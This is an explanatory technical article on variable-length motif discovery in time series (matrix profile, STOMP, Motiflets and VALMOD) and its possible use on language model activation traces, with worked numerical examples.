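# Variable-length motif discovery for neural network activation sequences

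## Activation sequences, motifs and the matrix profile

A motif is a stretch of a data series that recurs, nearly unchanged, elsewhere in the same series. Motif discovery is the automatic search for such stretches. Time series researchers began studying it in the early 2000s and have since applied it to seismograph recordings, electrocardiograms, household power use, insect feeding and DNA. Most algorithms require the motif's length as an input. Variable-length motif discovery methods drop this requirement or loosen it to a range of lengths.

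In principle, the same search works on the internal values of a neural network. As a language model reads or writes text, these values change from one token (a word or a piece of a word) to the next, and the ordered record of them is an activation sequence. A motif in such a sequence is a pattern of internal activity that recurs, so it may reflect a computation that the network repeats. The definitions below apply to networks without change, but the test results may not hold for them, because the developers of these algorithms worked with physical and biological recordings.

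### From activations to a trace

A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes text through a stack of layers. At every token position it holds a vector of several hundred to many thousand numbers, and each layer adds to that vector instead of replacing it. Interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, write the residual stream entering a layer as a matrix with one row per token and one column per dimension. The layer then adds an attention update, which brings in information from other tokens, and an update from a small feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. A text of T tokens therefore produces one matrix of T rows for every layer. *MicroLens* (2026), a viewer for these values, displays them as a grid with one cell for the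 vector at each layer and token.

An activation sequence is the series of activation vectors at one layer, in token order. Standard motif algorithms take a single number at each position, so the analyst has to reduce each vector to one number, which turns the sequence into a trace.

A common reduction is to project the vector onto a direction of interest. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, take their directions from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries, called features, in a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction d in activation space. For a hidden state x at token t, the projection is the dot product d · x, one number per token, which measures how strongly the state points along the feature. The autoencoder also supplies a second trace for each feature, its firing strength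 at each token. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) plots such firing strengths over four spliced texts. Different features switch on and off at the joins, and within a biology question some activity repeats at each multiple-choice option. Zhang and colleagues instead record the length (the L2 norm) of each attention head's output at every generated token.

These reductions lose different information. A norm keeps the size of an output but not its direction, so opposite outputs have the same norm. A feature's firing strength is zero almost everywhere. Luo and colleagues train dictionaries of 16,384 features and allow 20 active features per token, so an average feature fires at roughly one token in 800. The projection onto the same feature's direction, however, is generally nonzero at every token. This difference matters for motif search because the usual distance doesn't work on constant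 stretches, such as long runs of zeros.

An analyst can also skip the reduction and compare whole vectors. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2017) note in *Time series joins, motifs, discords and shapelets* that this only requires replacing the one-dimensional Euclidean distance with a multidimensional one. They add that using every dimension of high-dimensional data may be unwise.

### Windows, distances and motif pairs

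We write a trace of n tokens as t₁, t₂, …, tₙ. A subsequence, or window, is a contiguous stretch of the trace, given by its start i and length ℓ. The trace has n − ℓ + 1 windows of length ℓ.

Before comparing two windows, motif algorithms z-normalize each one by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The z-normalized distance d is the Euclidean distance between the normalized windows. It compares their shapes and ignores the level and scale of the activity.

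The distance is tied to correlation by a simple identity. After z-normalization, the squared values in each window sum to ℓ, and the products of paired values sum to ℓρ, where ρ is the Pearson correlation of the two windows. Expanding the squared differences gives ℓ + ℓ − 2ℓρ, and hence

d² = 2ℓ(1 − ρ).

Ranade (2026), in *Panache*, gives the identity in this form. Windows of identical shape have distance 0, uncorrelated windows have distance √(2ℓ), and windows that are vertical mirror images of each other have distance 2√ℓ, the largest possible value.

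Suppose a trace of ten tokens has the values 1, 3, 5, 3, 2, 2, 4, 8, 10, 6, and ℓ = 4. The window starting at token 1 is (1, 3, 5, 3), with mean 3, deviations from the mean (−2, 0, 2, 0) and standard deviation √2. The window starting at token 7 is (4, 8, 10, 6), with mean 7, deviations (−3, 1, 3, −1) and standard deviation √5. The products of the paired deviations sum to 6 + 0 + 6 + 0 = 12. Dividing by ℓ and by both standard deviations gives ρ = 12 / (4 × √2 × √5) ≈ 0.949. The identity then gives d² = 8 × (1 − 0.949) ≈ 0.41, or d ≈ 0.64. The distance is small because both windows rise to a peak at their third token and then fall, although the second window's mean is more than twice the first's.

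A window's distance profile lists its distances to all windows of the same length. The smallest entry is 0, the window's distance to itself, and windows shifted by a token or two are usually close as well because they contain mostly the same values. Yeh and colleagues call these trivial matches. Algorithms therefore look for the nearest neighbour outside an exclusion zone around the window, usually ℓ/2 positions on either side. In the example, the window at token 5 is only 0.88 from the window at token 6. With an exclusion zone of two positions on either side, its nearest neighbour is the window at token 1, at a distance of 2.39.

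The width of the exclusion zone is a convention that varies between papers. Yeh and colleagues use ℓ/2, while the paper that introduced STOMP uses ℓ/4. Even at ℓ/2, two windows can share almost half their tokens and still count as separate, so "non-overlapping" in this literature means "outside the exclusion zone".

The matrix profile collects, for one length ℓ, the distance from every window to its nearest non-overlapping neighbour. A companion list, the matrix profile index, records where that neighbour is. For the ten-token trace the two look like this:

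| Window start | Values | Nearest neighbour starts at | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 3 | 7 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 3, 5, 3, 2 | 7 | 2.35 |
| 3 | 5, 3, 2, 2 | 7 | 3.72 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 2, 4 | 1 | 3.38 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 4, 8 | 1 | 2.39 |
| 6 | 2, 4, 8, 10 | 1 | 1.62 |
| 7 | 4, 8, 10, 6 | 1 | 0.64 |

The two lowest values mark the motif pair, the two non-overlapping windows of the given length that are closest to each other. Here they are the windows at tokens 1 and 7. High values mark windows that resemble no other window in the trace, so the matrix profile is also used to detect anomalies.

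A pattern may occur more than twice. *Matrix Profile Goes MAD*, by Linardi, Zhu and colleagues, defines a motif set as a motif pair plus every window whose distance to either member of the pair is below a radius r, which the user has to choose. Finding the pair takes most of the computation, and expanding it into a set adds little.

The z-normalized distance is undefined for a constant window, because the standard deviation is zero. Ranade's algorithm ignores such windows, and SCAMP, a program for computing matrix profiles, reports no neighbour for them. According to SCAMP's documentation, nearly constant windows can also produce large rounding errors. Most short windows of a sparse feature's firing strengths would be constant at zero, so the search would exclude them.

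Second, windows that contain a single spike all match, whatever its height. For example, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 9, 0) have correlation 1 and distance 0. A feature that fires on isolated tokens would therefore produce many perfect motifs that reveal little except that it fired more than once. Both consequences follow from the formula alone, and both favour projections over firing strengths as input.

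### Computing the profile with STOMP

The obvious way to compute a matrix profile is to compare every window with every other, value by value. This takes about n² comparisons of ℓ steps each, so the running time is O(n²ℓ). Yeh and colleagues give the example of a boiler whose pressure is recorded once a minute. Searching a year of readings with week-long windows of 10,080 values would take about 154 days at 0.0001 seconds per comparison.

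The faster algorithms start from the fact that the distance depends on very few quantities. If q(i, j) is the dot product of the raw windows starting at i and j, and μ and σ are their means and standard deviations, then

ρ = (q(i, j) − ℓμᵢμⱼ) / (ℓσᵢσⱼ).

Running totals of the values and of their squares give each window's mean and standard deviation in constant time, so only the dot products remain to be computed. STAMP, the first matrix profile algorithm, computes them one window at a time with the fast Fourier transform, which takes O(n² log n) time in total.

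STOMP, which Zhu, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Matrix Profile II*, introduced in 2016, gets rid of the logarithm. Imagine all the dot products in a square table, with i numbering the rows and j the columns. Moving one step down the diagonal, from (i − 1, j − 1) to (i, j), shifts both windows by one token. Each window loses its first value and gains a new last one, and everything in between stays paired as before. So

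q(i, j) = q(i − 1, j − 1) − tᵢ₋₁tⱼ₋₁ + tᵢ₊ℓ₋₁tⱼ₊ℓ₋₁.

In the ten-token trace, the windows at tokens 1 and 4 have the dot product 1×3 + 3×2 + 5×2 + 3×4 = 31. Subtracting the old first product, 1×3, and adding the new last product, 2×8, gives 44 for the windows at tokens 2 and 5. Computing the dot product of (3, 5, 3, 2) and (2, 2, 4, 8) directly also gives 44. The shortcut takes one subtraction and one addition for any window length.

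The first row and first column of the table have no predecessor on the diagonal, so STOMP computes them with the Fourier transform at the start. It then fills in the table row by row, each entry drawing on its upper-left neighbour. After each row it turns the dot products into distances, compares them with the best distances so far, and keeps the smaller ones. It never stores the whole table, and its memory use grows only in proportion to n. (The documentation of STUMPY, a Python library for matrix profiles, cites a variant that follows each diagonal instead of working through the rows and updates a centred sum of products in place of the raw one.)

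Computing one matrix profile therefore takes O(n²) time, with no factor of ℓ. In the timings of Zhu, Zimmerman and colleagues on a series of 131,072 points, STOMP took 4.23 minutes at both ℓ = 64 and ℓ = 512, but 2.92 minutes at ℓ = 1,024. They attribute the drop to fewer pairs of long windows, but the number of pairs shrinks by less than 2 percent at these sizes, so most of the drop must have another cause. Keogh (2023), in *Time Series Data Mining*, simplifies the running time to n² divided by a constant that depends on the machine.

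STOMP's running time does not depend on length, but STOMP is not the fastest algorithm at every length. On 262,144 points of smooth electrocardiogram data, Quick-Motif, an earlier exact algorithm, took 27 seconds at ℓ = 512, while STOMP took 501. At ℓ = 4,096, Quick-Motif took 695 seconds and STOMP took 490. Quick-Motif's running time also depends on the data, whereas users can predict STOMP's before starting. On noisy seismic recordings, Quick-Motif often ran out of memory.

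### Length as the remaining choice

Because STOMP finds the nearest neighbour of every window, it doesn't need several settings that older methods required. Many of those methods used a similarity threshold to skip distant pairs, but thresholds are hard to set. Yeh and colleagues show this with ten days of readings from the cooling units of a data centre, where a threshold of 0.6 returns no matches in the first five days and 108 in the second five. The user also doesn't have to decide beforehand how many motifs to look for. In an earthquake recording that Zhu, Zimmerman and colleagues searched, the four best motifs were sensor faults, and the fifth was a pair of genuine earthquakes more than thirteen years apart. A search limited to the top three motifs would have missed the earthquakes. Similarly, the closest match in an activation trace need not be the interesting one.

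Linardi and colleagues describe the history of motif discovery as a gradual removal of parameters. They count seven in the first motif algorithm (Zhu, Zimmerman and colleagues count four) and one, the motif length, in the current exact algorithms. Zhu, Zimmerman and colleagues don't consider the length a parameter. They call it "a user choice" that reflects what the user knows about the domain, and in their earthquake data halving or doubling it did little harm. However, Linardi and colleagues quote AspenTech, which makes software for the oil and gas industry, as saying that its early customers liked motif discovery but were "frustrated by the finicky setting of the motif length".

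Searching at the wrong length can hide a finding. Linardi and colleagues searched an electrical recording of a feeding insect, the Asian citrus psyllid. The best motif at 10 seconds showed the insect working its mouthparts through plant cells in search of a vein, while the best at 12 seconds showed it sucking sap. An entomologist who had searched only at 12 seconds could have concluded that the insect only fed.

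For a language model, the range of plausible lengths is much wider than from 10 to 12. Searching a trace with 5-token windows targets patterns about as long as a phrase, while 200-token windows target patterns closer in length to a paragraph or a whole step in a chain of reasoning. According to Ranade, a window that is too short breaks the event into fragments, and one that is too long mixes the event with its surroundings. The exclusion zone also grows with the window. A repetition that begins 60 tokens after the original lies well outside the zone of a 5-token window but inside that of a 200-token window, which reaches 100 tokens each way. The length of recurring computations in networks is an empirical question, and the analyst rarely knows the answer before searching.

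Another weakness of very short windows is that they match easily by chance. At ℓ = 2, z-normalization preserves only the direction of change, so every rising pair of values becomes (−1, 1) and every falling pair becomes (1, −1). In the ten-token trace, the five rising windows therefore match one another perfectly, as do the three falling windows, and the one constant window has no defined distance. A window of 2 is too short to be useful in practice, but the effect fades only gradually as windows grow, and a close match over 5 tokens is still far more likely to arise by chance than one over 200.

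Raw distances, by contrast, favour short motifs. By the identity, two windows with a correlation of 0.95 are 0.71 apart if they are 5 tokens long and 4.47 apart if they are 200 tokens long. Linardi and colleagues divide by √ℓ to compensate. Searching many lengths also takes a lot of computation. The diagonal shortcut works only between windows of the same length, and Ranade points out that existing methods for covering a range of lengths with complete profiles repeat the entire comparison for each length. Covering every length from 5 to 200 tokens this way would take 196 matrix profiles.

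The discussion so far assumes that all occurrences of a motif have the same length, though different motifs can differ in length, such as a 10-token pattern and a 150-token pattern in the same trace. Occurrences of a single motif can also differ in length, as when a network runs through the same steps over 40 tokens in one place and 60 in another. In *The Swiss Army Knife of Time Series Data Mining*, Zhu, Gharghabi and colleagues found two runs of what appears to be a dishwasher cycle in household electricity data that matched almost perfectly, but only after they stretched one to 164 percent of its length. A matrix profile compares only windows of equal length, so it can miss such a pair even when computed at every length. Dynamic time warping is a distance that handles variation in timing inside a motif by letting one window stretch or shrink locally to fit the other. *Matrix Profile XXII*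 (Alaee, Mercer and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact search for motifs under this distance.

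## The case for one window length, chosen well

When the motif length is unknown, the simplest approach is to choose one length and compute a single matrix profile. This has several advantages that a search over many lengths lacks, though papers on variable-length search mostly present it as a limitation.

### What a fixed length offers

The clearest advantage of using one window length is that it takes less computation. A matrix profile for one length requires one self-join, which compares every window in the trace with every other. On 500,000 points, Linardi and colleagues estimate that the STOMP algorithm needs a little over two hours per length, or about 320 days for all 3,841 lengths from 256 to 4,096. Their faster method for searching a range of lengths still begins with a complete self-join at the shortest length.

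Distances are also directly comparable when ℓ is fixed, and the closest pair is the most correlated pair. Any ranking across lengths depends on a correction that the analyst has to choose.

The length also doesn't have to be exactly right. *Finding and Visualizing Time Series Motifs of All Lengths* introduced the pan-matrix profile (a stack of matrix profiles for every length in a range), but it also describes motifs as "fairly robust to minor changes in length". Windows of 100 and 101 tokens that start at the same place share 100 values, so their distances to other windows usually differ little. In the earthquake data described earlier, even halving or doubling the length did little harm. Guessing too short is generally safer than guessing too long, because a short window still fits inside both occurrences of the pattern. An unsure analyst can therefore choose a shorter window, as long as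 it isn't so short that chance matches become common.

Fixing the window length also lowers the risk of mistaking a chance match for a motif, because the search compares fewer pairs. A trace of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million pairs of windows at any one short length, and nearly 10 billion across all 196 lengths from 5 to 200. The difference in risk is smaller than the difference in these counts, because neighbouring lengths compare almost the same values and their results are far from independent. An analyst who tries twenty lengths and reports only the one with the most striking motif loses this protection.

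Finally, people often know roughly how long their pattern lasts. A heart that beats 60 to 80 times a minute produces a pattern of about a second. *Towards a Near Universal Time Series Data Mining Tool* (2018), a thesis on the matrix profile, gives an example in which a one-hour window may find a thunderstorm and a one-day window may find a monthly calibration run. Someone interested in thunderstorms needs only the one-hour search. For a language model, people can make a similar estimate when the text has a fixed format, such as a prompt made of examples of equal length. Free-form reasoning gives them much less information about pattern length.

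### Learning the length from the data

An analyst who doesn't know the right length in advance can try to estimate it from the series itself. Ermshaus, Schäfer and Leser (2022) reviewed methods for doing this in *Window Size Selection In Unsupervised Time Series Analytics*, and describe choosing a window size as a preliminary step for many tools, including the matrix profile. Imani, Abdoli and colleagues report in *Multi-Window-Finder* that, in practice, the value mostly comes from experts or domain knowledge.

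dtaianomaly's *Windowing module*, part of a Python toolkit for anomaly detection, includes four automatic rules for choosing a window length. Two look for periodicity, one through the Fourier transform and the other through the series' correlation with shifted copies of itself. These suit heartbeats, but a language model may repeat a computation at irregular intervals. The strongest period in the trace, if it has one, could then be unrelated to the computation's length.

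Schäfer and Leser (2022), in *Motiflets*, base the choice of window length on the motifs instead. They start by replacing a different parameter, the radius r of a motif set, with the number of occurrences, k. They argue that few users can guess a sensible radius, but many can guess how often a pattern occurs.

The extent of a set of windows is the largest distance between any two of its members. The top k-Motiflet of length ℓ is the set of k non-overlapping windows of that length with the smallest extent. For k = 2, this set is the motif pair.

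The time needed to find the best set of k windows exactly grows exponentially with k. On 10,000 points, Schäfer and Leser's exact algorithm took 4 seconds for k = 7, 5.7 minutes for k = 8 and close to 12 days for k = 9. Their approximate algorithm computes the distances between all windows, groups each window with its k − 1 nearest non-overlapping neighbours, and keeps the group with the smallest extent. If the best set has extent d, the k − 1 nearest neighbours of any of its members lie within d of that member, so they lie within 2d of each other. The approximate extent is therefore at most twice the optimum, and in their tests it was usually much closer to the optimum.

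To choose k, the method computes the smallest extent d_k for every k from 2 up to a maximum K. These values can only stay level or rise as k grows. While there are further occurrences of the same pattern to add, they rise slowly. Once the occurrences run out, the next window has to come from somewhere else, or the whole set has to switch to a different pattern, and the extent jumps. Schäfer and Leser call such a point an elbow. They place one at k when the next increase is more than five times the previous one:

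(d_{k+1} − d_k) / (d_k − d_{k−1}) > 5.

(A small constant added to both differences prevents division by zero.)

To choose ℓ, the method repeats this calculation for each candidate length and looks for curves with long flat stretches, which indicate a pattern with many similar occurrences. It measures flatness by the area under the rescaled curve, divided by the number of elbows e:

score(ℓ) = (1/e) × Σ (d_k − d_min) / (d_max − d_min), summed over k = 2, …, K.

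The length with the lowest score wins. Suppose that K = 8 and that two candidate lengths give these extents:

| k | Extent at length A | Extent at length B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

At length A, the increase jumps from 0.1 to 2.6 after k = 6, a ratio of 26, so the curve has an elbow at six occurrences. At length B, the increase jumps from 0.1 to 1.0 after k = 3. Each curve has one elbow. The scores are 7.2 / 3.2 = 2.25 for A and 11.2 / 3.2 = 3.5 for B, so the method picks length A and reports a motif with six occurrences. (Schäfer and Leser give the score's range as 0 to 1. That would require dividing by the number of set sizes as well, which would not change the winner.)

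The rescaling makes different lengths comparable by cancelling the general growth of distances with √ℓ, but it also discards information about how close the matches are. A length where every match is poor can score as well as one where every match is excellent if the two curves have the same shape.

### How well the learned length works

Schäfer and Leser illustrate the rule on a 23-second electrocardiogram containing six calibration signals followed by sixteen heartbeats. The score was lowest at 0.8 to 1 second, about the length of a heartbeat. With the length set to one second, the extent curve had elbows at 6 and 16, matching the numbers of calibration signals and heartbeats. A single length can therefore recover two different motifs if they have similar durations. In a recording of muscle activity during skating, the method likewise found both 13 occurrences of a muscle's activation and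 12 of its recovery.

On a 45-minute sleep recording, the score had low points at 5 seconds and at 10 to 20 seconds. Schäfer and Leser match these to sleep spindles and K-complexes, two known patterns of brain activity. The match is doubtful, because they also state that the data came from a strain belt around the chest, which measures breathing. The result is more useful for showing that a rule designed to choose one length can produce several candidates.

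These results are encouraging, but they don't test the rule against known answers. The real recordings had no exact annotations, only rough descriptions in earlier papers. Schäfer and Leser built the reference for the comparison with other methods from values their own method had learned. They also planted motifs in 25 partly synthetic series, but there they gave every method the correct length. *MotiPlus and MotiSet* (Feremans, Schäfer and Meert, 2025) uses the same rule to pick lengths between 1 and 4 seconds for six songs, but it too supplies the true length in its labelled benchmark. Neither paper reports how often the rule recovers a known length.

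The formulas have further weaknesses. An elbow at k requires the extent of a smaller set, so a pattern that occurs only twice cannot produce one. The threshold also matters because the length score depends on the number of elbows, and Feremans and colleagues use a default of 1 where the original method uses 5. For each k, the original method also reports only the set with the smallest extent, so one motif can hide another with the same number of occurrences. MotiPlus removes this restriction by searching repeatedly outside the motifs already found, but it still works with one length at a time.

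A more serious problem for activation traces is that the method returns an answer even when a trace contains no motifs. Schäfer and Leser report that on random walks the extent curve is nearly straight and the method marks elbows wherever the curve bends slightly. An analyst who doesn't know whether a trace contains motifs would need a control, such as an artificial trace with similar autocorrelation but no planted repeats.

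Learning the length also cancels much of the saving in computation, because the method needs a new set of pairwise distances for every candidate length. Schäfer and Leser report that this took 1.5 seconds for the electrocardiogram, which has only 3,000 points, and 18.6 seconds for the sleep recording. The sleep recording has 269,286 points at full resolution, and a single search of a series that long took them 11 minutes, so they presumably learned the length on a reduced version. Testing fewer candidate lengths or learning the length on a sample of traces would restore the saving. Searching for motifs in traces that weren't used to choose the length would also keep that choice from making the motifs look stronger than they are.

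### Patterns that one length misses

One counterexample is the insect recording from the previous section, whose best motif is probing with a 10-second window and sap-sucking with a 12-second window. The lengths differ by only 20 percent, and even an expert could misjudge the right length by that much.

The second example, from *Finding and Visualizing Time Series Motifs of All Lengths*, shows how a window length chosen from expert knowledge can miss a pattern. A technician wants to remove the traces of eye blinks from the brain recording of a 66-year-old man in a sleep study. Blink shapes vary with the person and the sensor placement, so the technician searches the eye-movement channel for a template. The sleep literature suggests a length of 1.5 to 2.5 seconds. At 2.5 seconds, the best motif in a 100-second excerpt is a blink, and the full night contains hundreds more of the same shape.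 At 5 seconds, however, the best motif is a second kind of blink that does not overlap the first. The technician would have had good reason to stop after the first search, and would have left the second kind in the data.

The same paper uses the term "phase change" for the window length at which the best motif jumps to another place in the series. As the windows grow, each pair's correlation usually changes gradually, but the best motif jumps suddenly when another pair's correlation overtakes that of the current best pair.

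Suppose a trace contains a 40-token pattern whose two occurrences have a correlation of 0.99, and a 120-token pattern whose occurrences have a correlation of 0.95 at every window length up to 120. The shorter pattern is the best motif at window lengths up to 40 tokens. If the tokens around it are unrelated but equally variable, its correlation falls to about 0.97 at 41 tokens and 0.94 at 42, where the longer pattern becomes the best motif. An analyst who set the window to 45 tokens, five more than the shorter pattern's length, would have missed the best match in the trace.

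The window lengths that give different results can be far apart or close together. In a termite's mitochondrial DNA, converted to a numerical series, the pan-matrix profile shows unrelated motifs at lengths 68 and 610. Linardi and colleagues tracked the best motif over lengths from 1,024 to 1,124. In astronomical data it stayed in about the same region throughout, but in recordings of drivers' muscle activity it moved several times, first at length 1,058, only 3 percent above the shortest. Anomaly searches can be just as sensitive to length. In Linardi and colleagues' half-hourly counts of New York taxi passengers, a search with a 32-point window found an error caused by the end of daylight saving time, while a search with a 33-point window found an earlier stretch.

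### What a defender can answer

Linardi and colleagues accurately describe their insect figure as "an existence proof". It proves that one length can miss an important pattern, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Both papers introduce algorithms for searching many lengths, so their authors had reason to pick striking cases. The comparison of astronomical and muscle data comes closer to measuring frequency, but it covers a narrow range of lengths, and a jump in position doesn't necessarily mean that the kind of event changed.

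The examples also compare only the top motif at each length. The insect's probing might well appear as the second or third motif at 12 seconds, and a 2.5-second window could match part of the longer blink. Neither paper reports whether this happens. Checking lower-ranked motifs requires no new self-join, so a defender of a single length can fairly ask for that comparison before giving it up.

Some independent evidence supports using a single window length. In *Time Series Motif Discovery*, Guerrini, Germain and colleagues (2025) found that STOMP, given the average true motif length, outscored two methods that search a range of lengths on several real datasets. However, its accuracy dropped sharply on synthetic series whose two motifs differed in length, and someone analysing activations would rarely know the average motif length.

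The most practical reply is to run two or three lengths. If a window can find patterns from half to twice its length, windows of 10, 40 and 160 tokens cover patterns from 5 to 320 tokens with three self-joins. The analyst can read the three lists of motifs separately, without ranking motifs of different lengths against each other. In the eye-movement data, doubling the first length would have revealed the second kind of blink. The analyst could also choose the lengths from the low points of the Motiflets score.

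In a slightly simplified demonstration on the termite data, *Finding and Visualizing Time Series Motifs of All Lengths* shows that profiles at four widely spaced lengths, out of 800, were enough to locate one motif, but the much shorter second motif appeared only after more lengths were added. The insect recording is harder for this strategy because its two behaviours have lengths too close for a doubling grid to separate. Windows of 5, 10 and 20 seconds would find the probing at 10, but the sap-sucking would have to appear at another length or lower in one of the lists.

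## Exact search over a range of lengths: VALMOD

Searching only a few window lengths can't rule out motifs at the lengths in between. VALMOD (Variable Length Motif Discovery) searches every length in a range without computing a full matrix profile for each one. *Matrix Profile X* (Linardi, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) presented it as an exact algorithm. The user gives a shortest length ℓ_min and a longest length ℓ_max, and for every length in the range VALMOD returns the motif pair that a separate search at that length would find. The journal version, *Matrix Profile Goes MAD* (Linardi and colleagues, 2020), extends the method to anomalies and adds experiments on wider ranges.

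VALMOD computes one complete matrix profile, at ℓ_min, and keeps a short list of promising matches for each window. As the windows grow, it updates only these lists. It computes more distances only when a lower bound, a quickly computed value that never exceeds the true distance, shows that a match outside the lists could be closer.

### Why following the nearest neighbour fails

A window usually keeps the same nearest neighbour when its length increases by one. In a small example from Linardi and colleagues, the motif pairs of lengths 8 and 9 both start at positions 33 and 97. If every window kept its neighbour, computing the profile for the next length would require only one distance per window.

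However, a window's nearest neighbour can change with length. In the same example, the nearest neighbour of the window at 33 has moved from position 97 to position 1 by length 19, even though the series is fairly smooth. On noisy data, the order of the distances changes more often. A list of the closest matches at one length may therefore lack the closest match at the next, so VALMOD needs a ranking that stays the same as the windows grow.

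### A lower bound from a regression

Two windows start at i and j and have correlation q at length ℓ, and we extend both by k tokens. If we know every value of the longer window at j but only the first ℓ values of the window at i, the bound is the smallest distance the two could have at length ℓ + k.

The squared distance is a sum of ℓ + k squared differences, none of them negative, so dropping the last k cannot increase it. The remaining terms compare the first ℓ normalized values of the two windows. These values are known for window j, but for window i they depend on the mean and standard deviation of the whole longer window, and hence on the k unknown values. Whatever those unknown values are, normalization subtracts one number from every value in the window and divides by a positive one, so it turns each known value x of window i into ax + b, with the same a > 0 and b for every x.

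Finding the a and b that give the smallest sum is an ordinary least-squares regression of window j's values on window i's. In a regression with one predictor, the squared residuals add up to the total variation times (1 − q²). The total variation here is ℓ times the square of σ(j, ℓ)/σ(j, ℓ+k), because the first ℓ values of window j have standard deviation σ(j, ℓ) and normalization divides them by σ(j, ℓ+k), the standard deviation of the longer window. Taking the square root gives the bound for positive q:

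LB = √(ℓ(1 − q²)) × σ(j, ℓ) / σ(j, ℓ+k).

If q is zero or negative, the best-fitting line would be flat or slope downwards, which normalization cannot produce. The closest it can come is a nearly flat line, which explains none of the variation, so the factor (1 − q²) disappears:

LB = √ℓ × σ(j, ℓ) / σ(j, ℓ+k).

For example, in the ten-token trace from the first section, the length-4 windows at tokens 1 and 6 have a correlation of q = 0.67 and a distance of 1.62. Extending the window at token 6 from (2, 4, 8, 10) to (2, 4, 8, 10, 6) lowers its standard deviation from 3.16 to 2.83. Since q² = 0.45, the bound for length 5 is √(4 × 0.55) × 3.16/2.83 ≈ 1.66, which is below the true distance of 1.90. The windows at tokens 2 and 3 correlate negatively with the window at token 6, so both get the flat-line bound, 2 × 3.16/2.83 ≈ 2.24, which is below their true distances of 3.89 and 4.30.

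The bound is therefore tight for good matches and loose for poor ones. If the standard deviation doesn't change, it equals the current distance times √((1 + q)/2) for positive q. That is 99.7 percent of the distance at a correlation of 0.99, but only 87 percent at 0.5. For negative correlations it is at most 71 percent. (Linardi and colleagues describe the bound as the minimum possible distance. The true minimum is usually slightly higher, because the regression doesn't force the longer window i to have standard deviation 1. This costs a little pruning but no correctness.)

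### Why a short list per window is enough

For a given window j, the formula depends on the number of added tokens k only through σ(j, ℓ+k), which is the same for every possible match i. Lengthening the window by one token therefore multiplies all of its bounds by the same factor, σ(j, ℓ+k)/σ(j, ℓ+k+1), so their order never changes.

VALMOD can therefore rank each window's matches by their bounds once, at ℓ_min, and store only the p matches with the lowest bounds. The highest bound on this list is called maxLB. The common factor scales all of the window's bounds equally, so at every later length, each unlisted match still has a bound at least as high as the current maxLB and can't be closer than that.

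At each new length, VALMOD computes the true distances of the p listed matches. Each distance takes constant time to compute, because the list also stores the dot product and the running sums used in the distance formula. If the smallest distance is below maxLB, it is the window's exact nearest-neighbour distance, and Linardi and colleagues call the partial profile valid. Otherwise, an unlisted match could be closer, and the partial profile is non-valid.

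VALMOD must keep the correlation q in the bounds fixed at its value from the length at which it last computed the window's complete distance profile. If it updated q only for the listed matches, they could no longer be compared with the unlisted ones. VALMOD updates the stored dot products at every length, but uses them only to compute the true distances.

A non-valid profile doesn't necessarily require more work, because VALMOD is only looking for the closest pair in the whole series. None of a non-valid window's matches, listed or unlisted, can be closer than its maxLB. VALMOD therefore compares the lowest maxLB among the non-valid windows with the smallest distance from the valid ones. If that distance is smaller, it is the distance between the motif pair, and the search moves on to the next length. Otherwise VALMOD computes a complete distance profile for each non-valid window whose maxLB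 is below the best distance so far, and updates that window's list. If too many windows need this, it recomputes the whole matrix profile.

### An example at lengths 600 and 601

Linardi and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a series of 1,800 points with p = 5. They first compute the full matrix profile at length 600. The motif pair consists of the windows at positions 160 and 1136, and the list for the window at 160 looks like this:

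| Match starts at | Distance at length 600 | Lower bound | Distance at length 601 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1136 | 2.34 | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| 1135 | 2.58 | 2.57 | 2.58 |
| 1134 | 2.79 | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| 1133 | 3.00 | 2.99 | 3.00 |
| 1132 | 3.18 | 3.18 | 3.19 |

At length 601, VALMOD computes five distances for this window instead of 739. The smallest, 2.34, is below the maxLB of 3.18, so the partial profile is valid. The window at 1136 is still the nearest neighbour.

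The window at 620 has no such close match. Its smallest listed distance is 24.07, but its maxLB is only 20.69, so its partial profile is non-valid and its true nearest neighbour is unknown. No other non-valid window has a lower maxLB, and the pair at 160 and 1136 has a distance of only 2.34, so no undiscovered pair can be closer. VALMOD has found the exact motif pair for length 601 without computing a complete distance profile.

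This is an easy case. A distance of 2.34 at length 601 corresponds to a correlation of 0.995, while 24.07 corresponds to 0.52. The five listed matches are also the same match shifted by up to four positions. VALMOD applies the exclusion zone around the window itself but not among its matches, so near-copies of one good match can fill the list. A smooth series produces many such copies, so a trace that changes sharply from token to token should produce fewer, though nobody appears to have tested this on activations.

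### What the search guarantees

VALMOD is guaranteed to find the closest pair at each length, but not the nearest neighbour of every window, because it leaves most non-valid profiles unresolved.

The guarantee also covers some lower-ranked matches. Any window whose true nearest-neighbour distance is below the lowest non-valid maxLB must have a valid profile. In the example, every nearest-neighbour distance below 20.69 at length 601 is therefore exact, and the ranking is complete up to that point. The number of motifs this includes depends on the data, so an analyst who wants the fifth or tenth motif would need to check that its distance is below this limit.

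VALMOD also combines its results into a single output called VALMP, the variable length matrix profile. For each window start, it records the smallest length-normalized distance (the distance divided by √ℓ) found at any length, along with the raw distance, the length and the position of the neighbour. (The published pseudocode compares the new normalized distance with the stored raw one, but the accompanying text makes clear that VALMP should compare normalized distances with each other.)

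VALMP is less complete than an ordinary matrix profile. When a window's profile is non-valid at some length, VALMOD has no certain value to enter, so VALMP can miss a closer match at that length. If few windows have valid profiles, most entries come from ℓ_min, the only length with a complete matrix profile. A window with a high value in VALMP may therefore still have a close match at some length. Linardi and colleagues list computing a complete matrix profile for each length as future work.

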